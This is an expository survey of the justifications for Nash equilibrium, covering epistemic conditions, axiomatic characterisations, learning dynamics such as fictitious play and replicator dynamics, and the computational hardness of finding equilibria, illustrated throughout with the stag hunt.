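Even with a common prior, common knowledge of rationality leads only to correlated equilibrium. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for the weakest conditions that lead to a Nash equilibrium. They first observe that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each action is a best reply to the others. But people who choose at the same time usually don't know what the others will do.

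Their main theorems therefore concern knowledge of conjectures, where knowing something means assigning it probability 1. In a two-player game, if the payoff functions, the players' rationality and both conjectures are mutual knowledge, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

For the proof, let φ be player 1's conjecture about player 2, and let ψ be player 2's conjecture about player 1. Each conjecture is a probability distribution over the opponent's actions, so it has the same form as a mixed strategy.

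1. Take any action a to which ψ gives positive probability. Player 2 thinks that player 1 may choose it.
2. Player 2 is also certain that player 1 is rational, has the stated payoffs and holds the conjecture φ. These beliefs are compatible only if a is a best reply to φ.
3. This is true of every action to which ψ gives positive probability, so ψ, read as a mixed strategy, is a best reply to φ.
4. By the same reasoning with the players exchanged, φ is a best reply to ψ. So the pair (ψ, φ) is a Nash equilibrium.

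For example, suppose the row player in the stag hunt thinks the column player will choose stag with probability 0.9, and both know this. The row player's best reply is stag, so the column player must be certain that the row player will choose it. The row player knows this too, and so must be certain that the column player will choose stag, which contradicts the original 0.9. The hunters avoid such a contradiction only if each is certain that the other will choose stag, each is certain that the other will choose hare, or each thinks the other will choose stag with probability 2/3.

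The proof does not use common knowledge, although many game theorists had thought Nash equilibrium depended on it. Aumann and Brandenburger cite more than a dozen earlier works that suggested this, including two of their own.

However, the players' actions need not form an equilibrium even when their conjectures do. If each hunter thinks the other will choose stag with probability 2/3, and both know this, then both are indifferent between their actions. One may choose stag and the other hare, even though all the conditions of the theorem hold. So the theorem does not exclude this mismatched pair. It does exclude it when the conjectures form a strict equilibrium, because each player then has only one best reply and must choose it.

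### Three or more players

With three players, each player's conjecture is a probability distribution over the pairs of actions the other two may choose. Two players may disagree about what the third will do, and a player may think the other two players' choices are correlated. In either case the conjectures don't have the form of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player has one mixed strategy, independent of the others'.

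Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for three or more players therefore has stronger conditions. The players must have a common prior that gives positive probability to the event that their payoff functions and rationality are mutual knowledge and their conjectures are common knowledge. Then all the other players have the same conjecture about any given player, and the mixed strategies defined by these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

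They show by example that the common prior is necessary. Rowena and Colin play a version of matching pennies in which Rowena gets 1 if the coins match and Colin gets 1 if they differ. A third player, Matt, chooses west or east, which affects only his own payoff. West gives him 3 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, and east always gives him 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads with probability 1/2. The coins then match half the time, so west has an expected payoff of 1.5 and Matt chooses east.

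Now suppose Matt thinks both coins will show heads with probability 3/8, both will show tails with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/8. West then gives him an expected payoff of 2¼, so he chooses it. Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, and both expect Matt to choose west. All of this is common knowledge, and everyone is rational. Matt also thinks each coin is equally likely to show either side, so the players agree about each individual. But these shared conjectures are not an equilibrium, because west is not a best reply to two independent fair coins. The players cannot have a common prior, because Matt thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4, Rowena and Colin think the probability is 1/2, and everyone knows they disagree.

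In another example with the same payoffs, the players do have a common prior, but their conjectures are only mutual knowledge and again do not form an equilibrium. Similar examples exist in which the players know that the others know the conjectures, and so on for any finite number of levels. Aumann and Brandenburger also prove that mutual knowledge is enough if one assumes that the players agree about what each individual will do and regard everyone's choices as independent. But they found independence "dubious as an assumption", since a player may well have reason to think that two other people will act alike.

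### Weaker conditions

Barelli generalised the theorem for three or more players in 2009, and Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, weakened its conditions further. Their conditions apply only to certain pairs of players. The network formed by linking the players in each pair must stay connected when any one player is removed, so that agreement about that player can pass from neighbour to neighbour among the others. The players need not all believe that everyone is rational. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* relaxes the conditions differently, by allowing players to be unsure of their own beliefs.

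In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) study two-player games without assuming mutual knowledge of rationality or known conjectures. They consider rules that mark some of each player's actions as plausible, both in the whole game and in every smaller game made by deleting actions. They require all of a player's plausible actions to be best replies to the same belief, whereas rationalizability allows a different belief for each action. They also require that deleting implausible actions leave the plausible ones plausible, a condition they call inheritance. For almost all payoffs, a rule that meets both conditions always picks out the actions that the players use with positive probability in some Nash equilibrium.

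In the stag hunt, these conditions rule out the case where stag is the only plausible action for the row player and hare is the only one for the column player. In that case, one could delete hare for the row player and hare would have to remain plausible for the column player, but the column player's only best reply to stag is stag. The conditions do allow both actions to be plausible for both players, as in the mixed equilibrium, and then any pair of actions may occur.

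The result is strongest for zero-sum games. Almost all of these have a single equilibrium, and so do their smaller games, so exactly one rule meets the conditions. In other games, several rules may meet them, or none, even if the game has a unique equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt consider the choice among equilibria a matter of convention. Their approach also assumes some initial agreement, because a single rule decides what is plausible for both players. Two hunters who applied different acceptable rules could still choose different actions.

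### Where knowledge of conjectures could come from

Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players may reach an equilibrium by accident, without knowing anything about one another. The conditions also do not favour any particular equilibrium, because for every Nash equilibrium one can construct beliefs that satisfy them.

The most demanding condition is that the players know one another's conjectures. If each hunter is certain that the other will choose stag, and each knows that the other is certain, they have already solved their coordination problem. The theorem does not explain how they solved it or give a hunter without these beliefs a reason to adopt them. Aumann and Brandenburger did not intend it to, and they describe their framework as a language for stating what players do and believe, not for explaining why they do it or what they should do.

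They do give an example of how someone might know another person's conjecture. A car salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and a customer knows those statistics. She therefore knows what the salesman expects of her, though he may not realise that she knows. She learned this from a record of how earlier customers behaved, and could not have worked it out from the payoffs alone.

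## Axioms that single out Nash equilibrium

The axiomatic method sets aside the players' beliefs and studies a solution concept as a rule that must give answers for many games, whereas the theorems about knowledge concern the players of one game. Theorists state axioms about how the answers for related games should fit together, then prove which rules satisfy them. A joint strategy may seem reasonable in one game, but under the axioms, a rule that accepts it may also have to accept an absurd one in a related game.

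Crescenzi (2026), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, imagines an impartial selector who chooses a set of joint strategies, possibly an empty one, for each game. The selector follows four axioms:

1. Independence of irrelevant strategies: removing strategies that a solution does not use leaves it a solution.
2. Invariance to strictly dominated strategies: a strategy is strictly dominated if another gives the player more whatever the others do, and removing such strategies does not change the set of solutions.
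3. Joint dominance: if each player has a strategy that is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do, these strategies together form a solution.
4. Merging consistency: if a joint strategy is a solution of two games, it is also a solution of the larger game in which each player can use any of their strategies from either.

Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that satisfies independence, invariance, joint dominance and merging consistency. The first two axioms exclude every non-equilibrium joint strategy, and the last two require the solution concept to keep every equilibrium.

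### Excluding the non-equilibria

Suppose the selector accepts the joint strategy in which the row player hunts the stag and the column player hunts hares.

1. Remove stag from the column player's strategies. The solution does not use it, so by independence the solution survives.
2. The column player can now only hunt hares. The row player gets 0 from stag and 2 from hare, so stag is strictly dominated.
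3. Remove stag from the row player's strategies. By invariance, the set of solutions stays the same.
4. The only joint strategy left is for both to hunt hares. The original joint strategy no longer exists, so it cannot be a solution, which is a contradiction.

The proof for other games is the same. If a joint strategy is not an equilibrium, some player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In the reduced game where everyone else's strategy is fixed and that player has only the current strategy and the better one, the current one is strictly dominated.

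Someone who thinks that players may be wrong about one another can object to the first step. The row player may have chosen stag because they expected the column player to do so too, in which case removing the column player's stag removes the reason for that choice. The column player's stag is irrelevant only if the row player already knew that the column player would not use it. Rationalizability, which allows for mistaken conjectures, violates the axiom because it permits all four pairs of actions in the stag hunt, but only the hare pair once the column player cannot choose stag. The proof therefore still assumes that players are right about each other. This assumption enters through an axiom about deleting strategies, whereas Aumann and Brandenburger stated it explicitly as knowledge of conjectures.

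### Keeping every equilibrium

The other half of the proof shows why the selector must include the hare pair. If the column player in the stag hunt can choose only hare, then hare is best for the row player, so joint dominance makes the hare pair a solution. The hare pair is also a solution if the row player can choose only hare and the column player can choose either action. Merging these two smaller games gives the full stag hunt, so the hare pair must be a solution there too. The same argument applies to the stag pair.

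Any theory that selects one of these equilibria therefore violates joint dominance or merging consistency. Nash's argument about a known theory of rational play requires the theory to recommend a single joint strategy, so a theorist who accepts Crescenzi's axioms cannot also accept that premise.

Joint dominance would be hard to give up, since it only protects strategies that are best whatever happens. Merging consistency seems much easier to give up. Crescenzi adapted it from the theory of individual choice, where it is very plausible. Someone who would choose tea from a menu of tea and coffee, and also from a menu of tea and juice, should choose tea from all three. But combining two games, unlike combining these menus, can add options that were in neither, because it can create new joint strategies. In the example above, neither small game contains the stag pair, because in each one a hunter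 cannot hunt the stag. A selector who favours payoff dominance can accept the hare pair in both small games and reject it in the full game, where the stag pair is available and better for both hunters.

A selector who prefers the hare pair because it is less risky can reply similarly. If the column player can only hunt the stag, the row player takes no risk by hunting it too. After the merger, but not before, each hunter both risks being left alone with the stag and can do something about it.

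### Changing the number of players

Earlier axioms compared games with different numbers of players. Peleg and Tijs (1996), in *The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Forms*, characterised Nash equilibrium by three of them, which van Damme sets out. One-person rationality requires the solution rule to select all the best actions when there is only one player. Consistency requires that if some players commit to their parts in a solution, the others' parts are a solution of the game that remains. Converse consistency requires that a joint strategy is a solution of the whole game if, whichever players commit to their parts, the others' parts are a solution of the game that remains.

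These axioms exclude the outcome in which one hunter chooses stag and the other chooses hare. If the column player is committed to hare, the row player faces a one-person choice between 0 from stag and 2 from hare, so stag is not the best action. This argument adds little to the definition of a best reply. Anyone who doubts that players respond to what the others actually do would doubt the consistency axiom for the same reason.

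Norde et al. (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, showed that in finite games with mixed strategies, no rule can select among equilibria if it satisfies one-person rationality and consistency and always gives an answer. The result does not require converse consistency.

A variant of the stag hunt that adds a gamekeeper shows how the conflict arises. The gamekeeper either stays at home or patrols the wood. If the gamekeeper stays at home, the hunters have their usual payoffs. If the gamekeeper patrols, nobody can catch the stag, so a hunter gets 0 for choosing stag and 2 for choosing hare. The gamekeeper gets 0 for staying at home. When patrolling, the gamekeeper gets 1 if the row player chooses stag and −1 if the row player chooses hare.

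A hunter will choose stag only if the other does so with probability at least 2/3. If either chose stag in equilibrium, both would do so often enough that the gamekeeper would patrol, which makes stag the worse choice. So the only equilibrium is for both to hunt hares while the gamekeeper stays at home. A rule that always gives an answer, and gives only equilibria, must select it. If the gamekeeper is then committed to staying at home, the game reduces to the ordinary stag hunt, and consistency makes the hare pair a solution of it. With a gamekeeper who could make stag the better choice instead, the same reasoning would make the stag pair a solution.

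A selector could again object that, although the gamekeeper does the same thing in both games, the possibility of a patrol was what kept the hunters from the stag, and once it has gone they may sensibly reconsider. In *The consistency principle for set-valued solutions and a new direction*, Dufwenberg, Norde and colleagues instead extended consistency to solutions that give each player a set of strategies. They found that such solutions have desirable properties that solutions made of single joint strategies lack.

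### Tossing a coin between games

Crescenzi's theorem fits mixed strategies awkwardly. The proof requires games in which a hunter may, for example, hunt the stag with probability 2/3 or with certainty, but with no probability in between. The ordinary class of finite games with mixed strategies does not contain such games. Brandl and Brandt (2024), in *An axiomatic characterization of Nash equilibrium*, deal with mixed strategies directly and keep the number of players fixed. They require a rule to give at least one solution for every game and to satisfy three axioms:

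1. Consequentialism: two actions are clones if they give everyone the same payoffs whatever the others do. A player can divide probability between clones in any way, and deleting one changes nothing else.
2. Consistency, in a different sense from Peleg and Tijs's: if a joint strategy is a solution of two games with the same actions, it is also a solution if a coin toss decides between the games and the players must choose before the toss.
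3. Rationality: if one action is strictly better than all the player's others whatever the opponents do, the player uses it with positive probability.

Only Nash equilibrium satisfies all three axioms. The rationality axiom is very weak, since a player could satisfy it while using a much worse action most of the time. It rules out such play only in combination with the other two axioms.

For example, suppose again that a rule accepts stag for the row player and hare for the column player. Suppose the column player also has a clone of hare, so that the clone and stag are both unused. The joint strategy is still a solution if the labels of these two strategies are swapped, so it is also a solution when a coin toss decides whether to swap them. Before the toss, each unused label is equally likely to stand for stag or hare. Against either of these labels, the row player expects 2.5 from hare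 and 2 from stag. Against hare, which the column player actually plays, the row player gets 2 from hare and 0 from stag. Hare is therefore better against every label, but the row player plays stag, which violates rationality.

To show that a rule must keep every equilibrium, Brandl and Brandt express each game as a mixture of games in which the equilibrium in question is the only one, adding or removing clones where necessary. For the hare pair, suppose that when both hunters choose stag, one gets 6 and the other 2, and a coin toss decides who gets more. Before the toss, both expect 4 from the stag pair, so the game is the ordinary stag hunt. If both knew that the column player would get 2, the column player would do better with hares whatever the row player did, and the row player would then hunt hares too. The same holds with the roles exchanged. The hare pair is therefore the only equilibrium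 in both cases, so the rule must select it in each and, by consistency, in the stag hunt as well.

Someone who favours the stag pair will reject consistency here, with some justification. Joint stag hunting is stable before the toss and gives both hunters more than the hare pair, but after the toss the hunter with the smaller share has a reason to leave. Most well-known refinements also conflict with consistency, including trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which requires strategies to remain best replies when opponents make certain small mistakes.

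Rationalizability fails the same axiom. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, an action yields 2 if the opponent goes left and 0 if the opponent goes right, while the alternative yields 0 and 4. A second game exchanges left and right. A player can justify the action by expecting the opponent to go left in the first game and right in the second. But if the player must choose before a fair coin decides which game is played, the action has an expected payoff of 1 and the alternative 2, whatever the opponent does, so no belief justifies the action. The two justifications relied on different beliefs about the opponent, but the axiom applies only to what the players do.

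In *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, the longer version of their work, Brandl and Brandt (2023) study rules that satisfy the axioms only approximately. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that for any ε > 0, a rule that violates the axioms by a small enough amount selects only joint strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching, provided the rule still treats relabelled actions exactly alike. This makes the exclusion less sensitive to small deviations, since hunters who choose stag 99 per cent of the time come close to satisfying the equilibrium condition. But a joint strategy with very small gains from switching can still be far from every exact equilibrium, so the theorem limits how much players could gain without guaranteeing that they play close to an equilibrium.

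### Axioms that leave room for selection

*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) uses axioms that do not require a rule to keep every equilibrium. The main axiom, bracketing, applies when people play two unrelated games at once and add up the payoffs. Playing a solution of each game independently must then be a solution of the combined game. They also assume that players never use an action more often than one with a higher expected payoff, and that the rule treats all players alike.

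These axioms leave two possibilities. To see why, suppose the row player plays the stag hunt and also chooses between 1 and nothing. Suppose the rule predicts that the row player always takes the 1, and also accepts the mismatched pair in which the row player hunts the stag alone. In the combined game, the row player then always hunts the stag and takes the 1, for a total of 1. Hunting hares and declining the 1 would give a total of 2, but the row player never does this, which violates the second axiom. Smaller mistakes add up to the same violation when enough copies of the game are combined, so the rule can accept only Nash equilibria.

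If the rule instead predicts that the row player sometimes declines the 1, its solutions must be logit quantal response equilibria. In these, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff and λ ≥ 0 measures how strongly players respond to payoffs. With λ = 1, each hunter in the stag hunt chooses stag about 20 per cent of the time, and all four pairs of actions occur. Coherence across games therefore does not exclude mismatched hunters. Nash equilibrium requires a further assumption, such as that players never use strictly dominated actions.

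People may also fail to be coherent. The axioms imply that λ is the same in every game, but Sandomirskiy and colleagues note that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber rejected this experimentally in 2000. Sandomirskiy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bland in which most subjects treated combined games separately, even when this cost them money. An axiom may be a good requirement for a theory even if people don't satisfy it, so the characterisations support equilibrium much more as a standard for rational play than as a prediction of how people play.

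These axioms leave more room for equilibrium selection than the others do. A rule that keeps only the equilibria with the highest total payoff is consistent with bracketing, and it selects the stag pair. A rule that discards an equilibrium whenever another is better for everyone violates bracketing. Suppose one game has equilibria paying the two players (1, 2) and (5, 1), and another has equilibria paying (2, 1) and (1, 5). Neither game has an equilibrium that is better for both players, so this rule keeps all four. But playing the first equilibrium of each game pays (3, 3) in total, and playing the second of each pays (6, 6), so the rule rejects the first combination. Ranking equilibria by total payoff avoids this problem but requires comparing one player's gain with another's loss.

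Other axioms constrain refinements of Nash equilibrium. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Govindan and Wilson, 2025) considers rules that select connected sets of equilibria. Each set must contain an equilibrium that respects backward induction, the principle that players plan sensibly for every later stage of a game. Adding strategically irrelevant strategies or players must not change the selected sets. For almost all payoffs in games with successive moves, these axioms imply that every selected set contains a stable set, which is roughly a set of equilibria that survives all small perturbations of the players' strategies.

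Deciding what counts as irrelevant is difficult. Govindan and Wilson discuss an example from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens in which one player has a single strategy and the other is indifferent between left and right. If the first player is given an additional, strictly dominated strategy, a cautious second player chooses whichever of left and right is better against it, in case the first player uses it by mistake. That could be either one, depending on the added strategy, so a rule that required caution and also ignored all strictly dominated strategies would have no solution left for the original game. Crescenzi's invariance axiom also has this drawback. Govindan and Wilson consider caution more important, so they count an added strategy as irrelevant only if it leaves the other players with equivalent beliefs and the same ranking of their actions.

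Even these axioms do not determine whether the hunters pursue stag or hare. Each of the three equilibria of the stag hunt is stable on its own, since a small perturbation of the hunters' strategies always leaves an equilibrium nearby.

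## Whether repeated play and computation lead to equilibrium

The second interpretation of equilibrium in Nash's thesis, which he called the mass-action interpretation, relies on experience instead of reasoning. Jörgen Weibull explains it in his contribution to Kuhn and colleagues.

Nash imagined a large population for each position in the game. In the stag hunt there would be many row hunters and many column hunters, and chance would repeatedly pick one of each to hunt together. The hunters only need to "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages of the various pure strategies", without understanding the game or thinking about one another's reasoning. The share of a population that chooses an action corresponds to that action's probability in a mixed strategy. If the shares are stable and everyone learns what each action earns on average against those shares, people will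 use only the actions that earn the most. Every action in use is then a best reply, so the shares form a Nash equilibrium.

Nash's argument justifies excluding non-equilibrium joint strategies only under certain conditions. The same game must recur often, among so many people that nobody can influence their future opponents by what they do today. People must find out what they would earn from actions they don't use. The average frequency with which people use each strategy must also become stable, which Nash assumed. His argument therefore identifies where play can settle, but doesn't prove that it will.

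### Populations that copy success

Weibull shows that play can get stuck outside equilibrium when players ignore unused actions. Suppose hunters occasionally review their choices and tend to switch to actions that earn more than average, including actions nobody currently uses. Then the share of hunters choosing each action can stay constant only at a Nash equilibrium. But if hunters only copy others in their own population, and every row hunter chooses stag while every column hunter chooses hare, they have no other action to copy. The mismatch can then last forever, even though the row hunters get 0 and could get 2 by switching to hare.

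This state is fragile, because if a few row hunters tried hare, they would do better and the rest would copy them. Weibull proves that when imitation favours above-average actions, a state is a Nash equilibrium if it withstands small disturbances or if the populations converge to it after starting with every action in use.

The best-known model of this kind is the replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology. An action's share grows at a rate equal to the difference between its payoff and the population's average payoff. If a single population supplies both hunters and a share p of it chooses stag, then

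dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3p − 2).

The share of stag hunters grows if it is above 2/3 and shrinks if it is below. The mixed equilibrium is a resting point, but any disturbance sends the population towards all stag or all hare, depending on where it started. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith making the general point that, if a game has several stable states, explaining the present one requires knowing the ancestral population. Experience can therefore select an equilibrium for the hunters, but the payoffs alone do not determine which.

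Some populations never settle into an equilibrium. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives the example of side-blotched lizards, which have three kinds of male. Orange males dominate blue ones, blue males outcompete yellow ones by cooperating, and yellow males mate by sneaking past orange ones. When one kind becomes common, the kind with an advantage over it spreads, so the proportions keep cycling.

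### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, models how individual players learn. As Berger describes it, each player treats the opponent's past actions as evidence about a fixed mixed strategy and chooses a best reply to the frequencies of those actions.

Suppose the row hunter starts with stag and the column hunter with hare. In the second round, each replies to the one action they have seen, so the row hunter chooses hare and the column hunter chooses stag. Each has now seen stag half the time, which is less than the 2/3 that would make stag worthwhile. Both choose hare in the third round and in every round after that, because each further hare lowers the share of stag they have seen.

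Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved convergence in 1996 for potential games, in which a single function changes by the amount any player gains or loses by changing their action alone. The stag hunt is a potential game, with a function that equals 2 for the hare pair, 1 for the stag pair and 0 for each mismatched pair. A hunter loses 2 by leaving the hare pair for stag and 1 by leaving the stag pair for hare, and the function falls by the same amount in each case.

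However, players can fail to coordinate even when the frequencies of their choices converge. Suppose two players each name heads or tails, and both get 1 if they name the same side and 0 otherwise. The row player starts with a slight expectation of heads, as if they had already seen heads 1.5 times and tails once. The column player starts with the opposite expectation. In the first round, the row player names heads and the column player names tails. Each observation reverses the player's expectation, so both switch sides in every round. Each player's frequency of heads approaches one half, as in the mixed equilibrium, but the players never match, whereas in that equilibrium they would match half the time.

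In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young give examples of coordination games in which even the frequencies of play fail to converge. They find that players who eventually forget old rounds and occasionally act at random coordinate in the long run with probability 1.

Convergence can also be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that in zero-sum games the distance from equilibrium after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game in which the distance shrinks like t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) proves that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero, even if the players never face a tie. With an exponent of −1/10, halving the distance takes 1,024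 times as many rounds. For potential games, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports an exponential rate in the worst case. A proof of eventual convergence is therefore weak support for a prediction about people who play a few dozen times.

### Shapley's cycle

Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (circulated in 1963, published in 1964) gives a counterexample to the claim that fictitious play always converges. In a simple version, each player names A, B or C. The row player wants to match the column player's letter, and the column player wants to name the letter after the row player's, with A following C.

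| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, each player plays each letter with probability 1/3 and gets 1/3 on average. Suppose that both start with A, and that a player who faces a tie keeps their current letter. The column player moves to B, and after two rounds the row player follows. Once the row player has named B often enough, the column player moves to C. With the row player's letter first, play passes through AA, AB, BB, BC, CC and CA, for 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 19 rounds respectively. It then returns to AA for 29 rounds.

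Each run is longer than the last because a player has to see enough of the new letter to outweigh the past record. The latest run is always a large part of that record, so the frequencies keep swinging and never approach 1/3. One player gets 1 in every round, so together they earn more than the 2/3 they would earn in total at equilibrium.

Fictitious play is a crude model of real players, who would probably notice an opponent naming the same letter 19 times in a row. But the cycle doesn't depend on this one learning rule. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, report that later work found the cycle to be surprisingly robust.

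### Players who do not know one another's payoffs

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2003) look for the reason so many learning rules fail. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They prove that no uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium, even for games with a single equilibrium. The proof does not assume that players try to increase their payoffs, so the obstacle is their lack of information about each other's payoffs rather than how cleverly they respond.

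One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan in which three players each choose heads or tails. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. In the only equilibrium, each chooses heads with probability 1/2.

1. Suppose the first player drifts to a probability slightly above 1/2 while the others stay at 1/2.
2. If the third player's payoffs were slightly different, this new position would be the equilibrium. A successful rule would then have to leave the first player there.
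3. The first player's rule cannot take the third player's payoffs into account, so it must leave the first player there in the original game too.
4. The same is true of the other players, so nobody corrects their own drift.

The matrix that describes movement near the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. This rules out the kind of convergence Hart and Mas-Colell require, which needs every eigenvalue to have a negative real part.

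The theorem also helps explain why learning works in zero-sum games, where players can infer their opponent's payoffs from their own, so an uncoupled rule does not deprive them of that information. Hart and Mas-Colell also contrast their result with Aumann and Brandenburger's observation that rational players who know their own payoffs and one another's strategies must be in equilibrium. Players using an uncoupled rule have this same information, but it does not ensure that they reach an equilibrium when they start outside one.

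The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that respond only to the current state. Random rules can do more. Hart and Mas-Colell mention an uncoupled rule by Foster and Young that keeps play near equilibrium most of the time, though play leaves again infinitely often. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, studied random rules in general, some of which reach approximate equilibria. Reaching one is alone a weak defence of equilibrium, since players who changed strategies at random would also come close to one eventually.

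Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction on what players know. They prove that for a certain two-player game with three actions each, no continuous, deterministic process that stays put at every Nash equilibrium converges in their sense. Convergence in this sense requires some quantity to fall steadily along every path until the process reaches an equilibrium, and to have the same value at all connected equilibria.

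The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while its joint strategies fill a solid region without holes. Not every path can run steadily down to the loop, because following the paths would then continuously shrink the solid region into a thin band around the loop. The band has a hole, and continuous shrinking cannot create one.

The example depends on exact ties between payoffs. In almost all games, a process that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium meets the definition. Such a process is hardly a model of learning, because the players would need to know the equilibrium before they started. An earlier preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), extends the result to approximate equilibria in a family of games that does not depend on exact ties. The extension requires the process to stop at every approximate equilibrium, which a reasonable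 learning rule need not do. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem is therefore the more serious objection to the mass-action argument, since people usually don't know one another's payoffs.

### Learning that does converge

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule come to play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, at least approximately, if their priors meet a certain condition. The discussion of *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives this condition as mutual absolute continuity, which roughly means that no player assigns probability 0 to something the players' strategies could bring about.

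The conditions described as generous in that discussion are quite demanding. In fictitious play, a player in effect believes that the opponent draws every action from the same distribution. If that were true, the frequencies of the opponent's actions would converge with probability 1. In Shapley's game they never converge, so both players observe something to which they had assigned probability 0. A player could avoid this by considering more possibilities, but the opponent's strategy depends on the opponent's own beliefs, which may be just as complicated. The condition therefore requires the players to already understand one another to some degree.

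The theorem also concerns equilibria of the whole repeated game, which may include actions that are not best replies in a single round. Two hunters in the prisoner's dilemma version may both keep hunting the stag because each expects the other to retaliate against him if he stops. So the theorem does not justify excluding that pair of actions from repeated play.

Other learning rules require much less of the players but lead to a weaker conclusion. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned over past rounds by replacing one action with another every time they used it. If every player's average regret falls to zero, the overall distribution of joint actions approaches the set of correlated equilibria, because the inequality that defines these equilibria is the same no-regret condition. Hart and Mas-Colell cite uncoupled rules that achieve this, including one by Dean Foster and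 Rakesh Vohra from 1997. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues note that the distribution approaches a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, under a weaker condition that compares a player's record only with using one action throughout.

Suppose the players in Shapley's game spent equal time on each of the six pairs in the cycle. Whenever the row player named A, the column player would name A half the time and B half the time, so switching from A to B would have gained nothing. The same is true of the other letters and of the column player. The players would have no regrets, and each would average 1/2, compared with 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium.

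In the stag hunt, hunters who learn in this way will choose different actions in at most 4/9 of rounds in the long run, which is the limit for correlated equilibrium. This rules out permanent mismatch but still allows a great deal of non-equilibrium play. The limit also applies only to averages, and Milionis and colleagues point out in their preprint that these can converge while actual play cycles or is even chaotic, including in zero-sum games.

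### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Computer scientists also object that Nash's existence theorem gives no fast way to find an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding one is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng showed that this holds even for two players. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes PPAD as covering problems that certain mathematical arguments guarantee have solutions, but that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

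A solution can be certain to exist and still be hard to find. In a finite building where each room has at most one entrance and one exit, someone who starts in a room with an exit but no entrance can never return to an earlier room. They must eventually reach a room with no exit, which represents the solution. But a short description can specify a building with more rooms than anyone could walk through. Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for the class of problems with this structure, called PPAD, which means that a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

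This matters for learning because, if some simple process brought players to equilibrium quickly in every game, a computer could find equilibria quickly by simulating that process. Finding a close approximation to an equilibrium is PPAD-complete too. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts that finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for another class, FIXP.

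Choosing among equilibria can be harder still. It is NP-hard to determine whether a game has more than one equilibrium, or one that gives the players at least a certain payoff. A theory in which players must find the best equilibrium may therefore require more computation than one in which they can find any equilibrium.

The usual reply is that these results concern worst cases, which need not be typical. Anyone can find the equilibria of the stag hunt, and fast methods exist for all two-player zero-sum games. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* gives a method that is fast on average for most games whose payoffs are random zeros and ones. This is a good reply to the claim that people can never find equilibria, but a weaker defence of equilibrium as a universal prediction, because hard cases also occur in models that economists care about. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price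 Auctions* describes PPAD-completeness results for first-price and second-price auctions. The difficulty depends on the details of the game, since one first-price model has a single equilibrium that a fast method can approximate.

A correlated equilibrium is easy to compute in a game given by a payoff table, because its conditions are linear inequalities. But *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that in polytope games, where each player's options form a region bounded by flat faces, even an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard to compute as a Nash equilibrium.

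Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, study learning processes that may take any number of steps, provided players can compute each step quickly. They conjecture that no such process converges to equilibrium in every game unless PPAD problems can be solved quickly. They prove a weaker version for processes with an easily computed measure of progress, and show why a standard type of proof is unlikely to settle the full conjecture.

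They also propose to replace Nash equilibrium with a description of where the replicator dynamics lead from each starting point. In the stag hunt, this would keep the stag pair and the hare pair, which attract nearby populations, and drop the mixed equilibrium, which repels them. In games where play keeps cycling, the solution would be the cycle, including joint strategies that Nash equilibrium excludes.

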